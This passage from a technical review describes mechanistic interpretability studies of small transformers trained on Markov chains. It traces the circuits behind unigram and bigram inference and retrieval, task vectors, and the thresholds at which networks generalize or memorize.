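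Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head and one feedforward block per layer, on 8 to 1,024 chains for a million steps. They then looked for the circuit behind each of the four strategies.

Their method works because each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. The input to a later block is therefore a sum with a separate term for each earlier block, and researchers can alter one term without changing the others. They also separated the operations inside each attention layer, which gave 23 connections in the network.

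To cut a connection, the researchers replaced the vector passing along it with its average over 512 sequences, which removes the information it carries about any particular sequence. They measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after each cut and kept only the connections whose removal made a large difference. Then they cut all the other connections at once to see whether the remaining circuit still worked. After they added or removed at most two connections per circuit, all four circuits reproduced much of the full network's behaviour.

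| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Averages all states | Not needed | First feedforward block converts the average into a prediction |
| Unigram retrieval | Averages all states | Minor role | Both feedforward blocks combine the average with the current state |
| Bigram inference | Finds the previous state | Finds what followed earlier copies of the current state | Second feedforward block converts the result into a prediction |
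| Bigram retrieval | Finds the previous state | Averages information about pairs over the whole sequence | Second feedforward block combines the average with the current state |

The bigram inference circuit is a statistical induction head. Bigram retrieval uses the same first step, but its second attention layer doesn't search for matching states.

The retrieval circuits in the table come from a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the traced bigram retrieval circuit performed poorly by itself, and restoring single connections helped only a little. These networks still responded as expected when the researchers swapped information between sequences, so they probably use the same basic method with more connections between blocks.

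### How a network recognizes a stored chain

Bigram retrieval has three steps. The first attention layer and feedforward block encode each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the n pairs in the context:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second feedforward block then decodes φ together with the current state to predict the next state. The average φ is a task vector, an activation pattern that represents the task inferred from the context.

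The two stored chains from the earlier example stay in their current state with probability 0.9 and 0.1. If the encoder assigns +1 to each stay (AA or BB) and −1 to each switch (AB or BA), a long sequence from the first chain averages about 0.8, and one from the second averages about −0.8. The context A A A B B has three stays and one switch, so it averages 0.5. This is closer to the first chain's average, so the decoder uses that chain's probabilities and predicts B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1.

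The encoding has to be nonlinear. If it only added a number for the previous state to a number for the current state, the values for AA and BB would add up to the same total as those for AB and BA, so the average couldn't separate stays from switches. Attention can only produce sums of this kind, so the circuit needs a feedforward block before it averages.

To test this account, Gibson and colleagues swapped task vectors between sequences. They ran a network on a sequence from one chain and saved the output of the second attention layer. Then they ran the network on a sequence from another chain, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. The network then made predictions using the first chain's transition matrix and the second sequence's current state. Swaps in the other direction had the corresponding effect. The decoder therefore gets the identity of the chain from the task vector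 and the current state by a different route. A similar swap worked for unigram retrieval, where the first attention layer produces the task vector.

The swap doesn't show whether the vector holds the probabilities of the stored chains or the pair frequencies from which the decoder works those out. To find out, the researchers trained linear decoders to read each kind of information and compared the results with those for vectors designed to carry one or the other. When the number of chains was small enough for the network's width, its task vectors carried more information about the chain's identity than vectors designed for pair frequencies did. The task vectors never carried more information about pair frequencies than vectors designed for chain probabilities did.

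*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) supports this reading with a study of six-state chains. On training chains, a network's activations were close to a weighted mixture of fixed vectors, one for each chain, plus a component for the current state. The weights approximated the Bayesian posterior over the training chains. On unseen chains, networks that had trained on enough chains used a separate set of directions, nearly perpendicular to those vectors. A single network can therefore contain both strategies, which is consistent with the mixtures of formulas that Park and colleagues found in their networks' outputs.

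### The first threshold

The first threshold is the number of chains above which an induction head forms at some point in training. Gibson and colleagues counted a head as formed when the second layer put more than 45% of its attention on states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. By this measure, the threshold was about 94 chains.

As in Park and colleagues' experiments, networks below the threshold went from unigram inference to unigram retrieval and later to bigram retrieval. The other networks formed an induction head, and the time this took did not depend on the number of chains.

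Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, others still had none after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. Nguyen and Reddy saw the same split in about 250 runs near their own threshold. In their model, the time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on the attention head's initial weights, so small random differences in those weights can greatly change the timing. If the head develops too slowly, memorization removes most of its training signal and it never forms.

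A simple model of the race in the Markov-chain networks treats the prediction as a mixture of two circuits:

prediction = g × general circuit + (1 − g) × memorizing circuit

Here g is the general circuit's share of the mixture, a number between 0 and 1. Training increases g when the general circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the memorizing circuit does. Each circuit's training signal is also proportional to its share, so an early lead tends to grow. When g reaches 0.9, for example, the general circuit's share is nine times the memorizing circuit's.

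At this threshold, the general circuit, an induction head, competes with unigram retrieval. Adding chains favours the induction head because it makes unigram retrieval slower to learn and less accurate. Accuracy falls because more of the stored chains have similar state frequencies, which a short context can't distinguish.

Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned each circuit. To slow the general circuit, they reduced the gradient for first-layer attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. This changed how the network learned but not how it calculated its predictions, and the threshold roughly doubled. Capacity can't explain the increase, because the network was the same size and could represent the same solutions as before.

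The second experiment sped up memorization by giving the second feedforward block a learned vector that identified the true chain. The threshold rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret because the network no longer had to identify the chain from the context, so retrieval became more accurate as well as quicker to learn. Still, networks with this help memorized several hundred chains instead of forming an induction head, so their decoders had not reached capacity at 94 chains.

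Separate checks found that each change affected the intended circuit and had little effect on the other one.

Networks without help also memorize more than 94 chains if training continues. Similarly, the six-layer network in modular arithmetic learned a general solution to 256 tasks and later lost it. The network trained on chains is probably large enough to memorize more than 94. It has about 91,000 weights, while 94 ten-state chains have about 8,500 free probabilities (90 each).

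Capacity can still affect this threshold indirectly, by changing how fast a network memorizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that, across networks and data sets of various sizes, memorization time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill, so larger networks memorized the same data faster. This may be why Park and colleagues' threshold rose so steeply with network width.

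### Why generalization is temporary

An induction head can form first and still be replaced later, because retrieval remains more accurate on the training chains. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, with 128 stored chains, bigram retrieval gets close to its best possible loss after about 100 states, while bigram inference needs about 10,000 states to do as well. Their training sequences had at most 256 states, so a network that had learned bigram inference could still reduce its loss by learning to recognize the training chains. This second stage of learning is slow because the remaining gain is small.

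The labelling network could also lose its general solution, but for a different reason. After the attention head learns to copy, the feedforward block keeps memorizing very slowly. As it memorizes more, copying does less to reduce the loss, and weight decay shrinks the attention head's weights. In the simplified model, copying did not fade without weight decay.

Weight decay probably matters more in the labelling problem because copying gives the right answer for training items as well as new ones. A network that has memorized the labels can therefore keep its copying circuit without making its predictions worse. With Markov chains, inference and retrieval give different predictions on the training chains, so a network that continues to rely on inference has a higher loss.

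### The second threshold

Gibson and colleagues propose, by extrapolation, that generalization becomes permanent above about 7,000 chains. Nobody can observe this threshold directly, because a network that still generalizes at the end of a run might memorize its chains if trained longer.

To estimate it, they measured how long each network took to return to memorization. They started the clock when the induction head formed and stopped it when the training loss fell below that of exact bigram inference, which is possible only with some memorization. Apart from a small correction, the median time over four seeds followed

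time ∝ 1 / (7,000 − K)²

The 7,000 and the exponent of about 2 come from fitting this formula to the measurements. According to the formula, memorization takes about four times as long to return with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and about 100 times as long with 6,400. At 7,000 the predicted time is infinite. A curve that rises steeply but stays finite might also fit the measurements, in which case there would be no second threshold.

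The researchers made a separate estimate from individual chains, counting a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 lower than that of bigram inference. They chose this margin because the losses of networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains varied by about that much.

The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, so the researchers fitted each curve to estimate its final height. Above about 256 chains, the estimated final share began to fall, so these networks would memorize some of their chains but not others. A straight line through the falling values reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. This estimate requires extrapolating twice, first to the end of training and then to larger numbers of chains. It agrees reasonably well with the figure of 7,000, but both depend on slow memorization continuing as it did during the runs.

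Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model of the bigram retrieval circuit to find out what might limit the number of stored chains. It receives neighbouring pairs directly, encodes them with one feedforward block, averages the results and decodes the average with another block. It has no attention and can't form an induction head. For each version of the model, they searched for the largest K at which it still beat bigram inference on its training chains.

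Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed this limit, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers reduced it about tenfold. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a size of about 100 numbers. Recognizing a chain is therefore easier for this model than turning the task vector into the right transition probabilities.

The full network could plausibly also have a capacity limit in the thousands of chains, since 7,000 chains have 630,000 free probabilities, about seven times its number of weights. This comparison is rough because the network can beat bigram inference without storing each probability exactly. The reduced model also trained for only 400,000 steps, so a decoder that learned slowly would appear to have too little capacity. The evidence for a capacity limit at the second threshold is therefore weaker than the evidence for a race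 at the first.

### Generalizing with a task vector

As the number of chains it was given grew, the reduced model unexpectedly learned to predict new chains about as well as bigram inference, even though it had no induction head. This required a task vector with about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of ten states. A vector of that size can hold the whole table of pair frequencies, from which the decoder can read the row for the current state.

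When trained on few chains, the same model memorized them even when its task vector was large enough for the full table. The number of training tasks therefore affects how a network uses this circuit, as well as which circuit it forms.

Gibson and colleagues confirmed this in the full transformer. They forced the second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence, which rules out an induction head. All four strategies still appeared once the network's width reached about 100. Finding a task vector inside a network therefore does not establish that the network retrieves stored tasks.

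This route to generalization needs more space than an induction head, which collects only the transitions out of the current state. The standard network was 64 numbers wide, too narrow to hold the whole table in this form. In a related result, Yan and colleagues proved that if new tasks can vary in many more ways than the stored task vectors can represent, an accurate network must represent some of that variation outside the space those vectors span.

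### Predicting when generalization starts and ends

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* derives a similar period of temporary generalization by counting how many numbers a learner has to estimate. The training data consist of N documents of T words each. Each document has one of K topics, and its words are drawn independently from that topic's fixed probabilities over V words.

A learner that retrieves topics has to estimate K(V − 1) free probabilities. Even for the best possible learner, the average excess loss from estimating them is about

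K(V − 1) / 2NT

Retrieval therefore becomes accurate only when the number of training words, NT, is larger than about KV. The general rule adds one to each count and is the same for every topic. A learner that fits this rule as a V-by-V table needs about V²/2G words regardless of the number of topics, where G is the rule's improvement over guessing all words equally often.

If K is much larger than V/2G, the general rule appears first and lasts until the training data contain roughly KV words. With 32 words and 512 topics, for example, retrieval should begin to take over at around 16,000 training words, or 128 documents of 128 words. Doubling the number of topics doubles that word count but doesn't delay the general rule.

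One-layer transformers followed these predictions closely. When the researchers plotted loss against NT/KV, results for different vocabularies and numbers of topics fell on nearly the same curve, without any fitted constants. Performance on new topics improved at the predicted point and worsened when the networks began to specialize.

The theory assumes a learner that can store every topic, so it has no equivalent of the second threshold. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* concludes that generalization must eventually end as the data grow, unless regularization, a limited network or a limited training budget prevents this. A decoder that can't store more than a few thousand chains would be a limited network, so the theory is compatible with the proposal that generalization is permanent above 7,000 chains.

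The topic theory also measures progress by the amount of distinct training data, while the Markov-chain experiments measure it by training steps. Gibson and colleagues generated new sequences at every step, so longer training always meant more data. Their measurements of when memorization returns therefore can't separate a shortage of data from slow learning. The experiment that slowed only the general circuit is more informative about learning speed, because it changed how the network learned from the data without changing the data.

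Wurgaft and colleagues explain the same pattern without referring to circuits. In their formula, a network's preference for memorization depends on how much memorizing lowers the training loss, minus a penalty for its extra complexity. The penalty dominates early in training, and the loss advantage builds up later. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. With three fitted constants, the formula closely matched networks trained on urns, regression and classification. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty, in line with their faster memorization. The formula covers only two strategies, so it would have to be extended to describe the four that appear with Markov chains.
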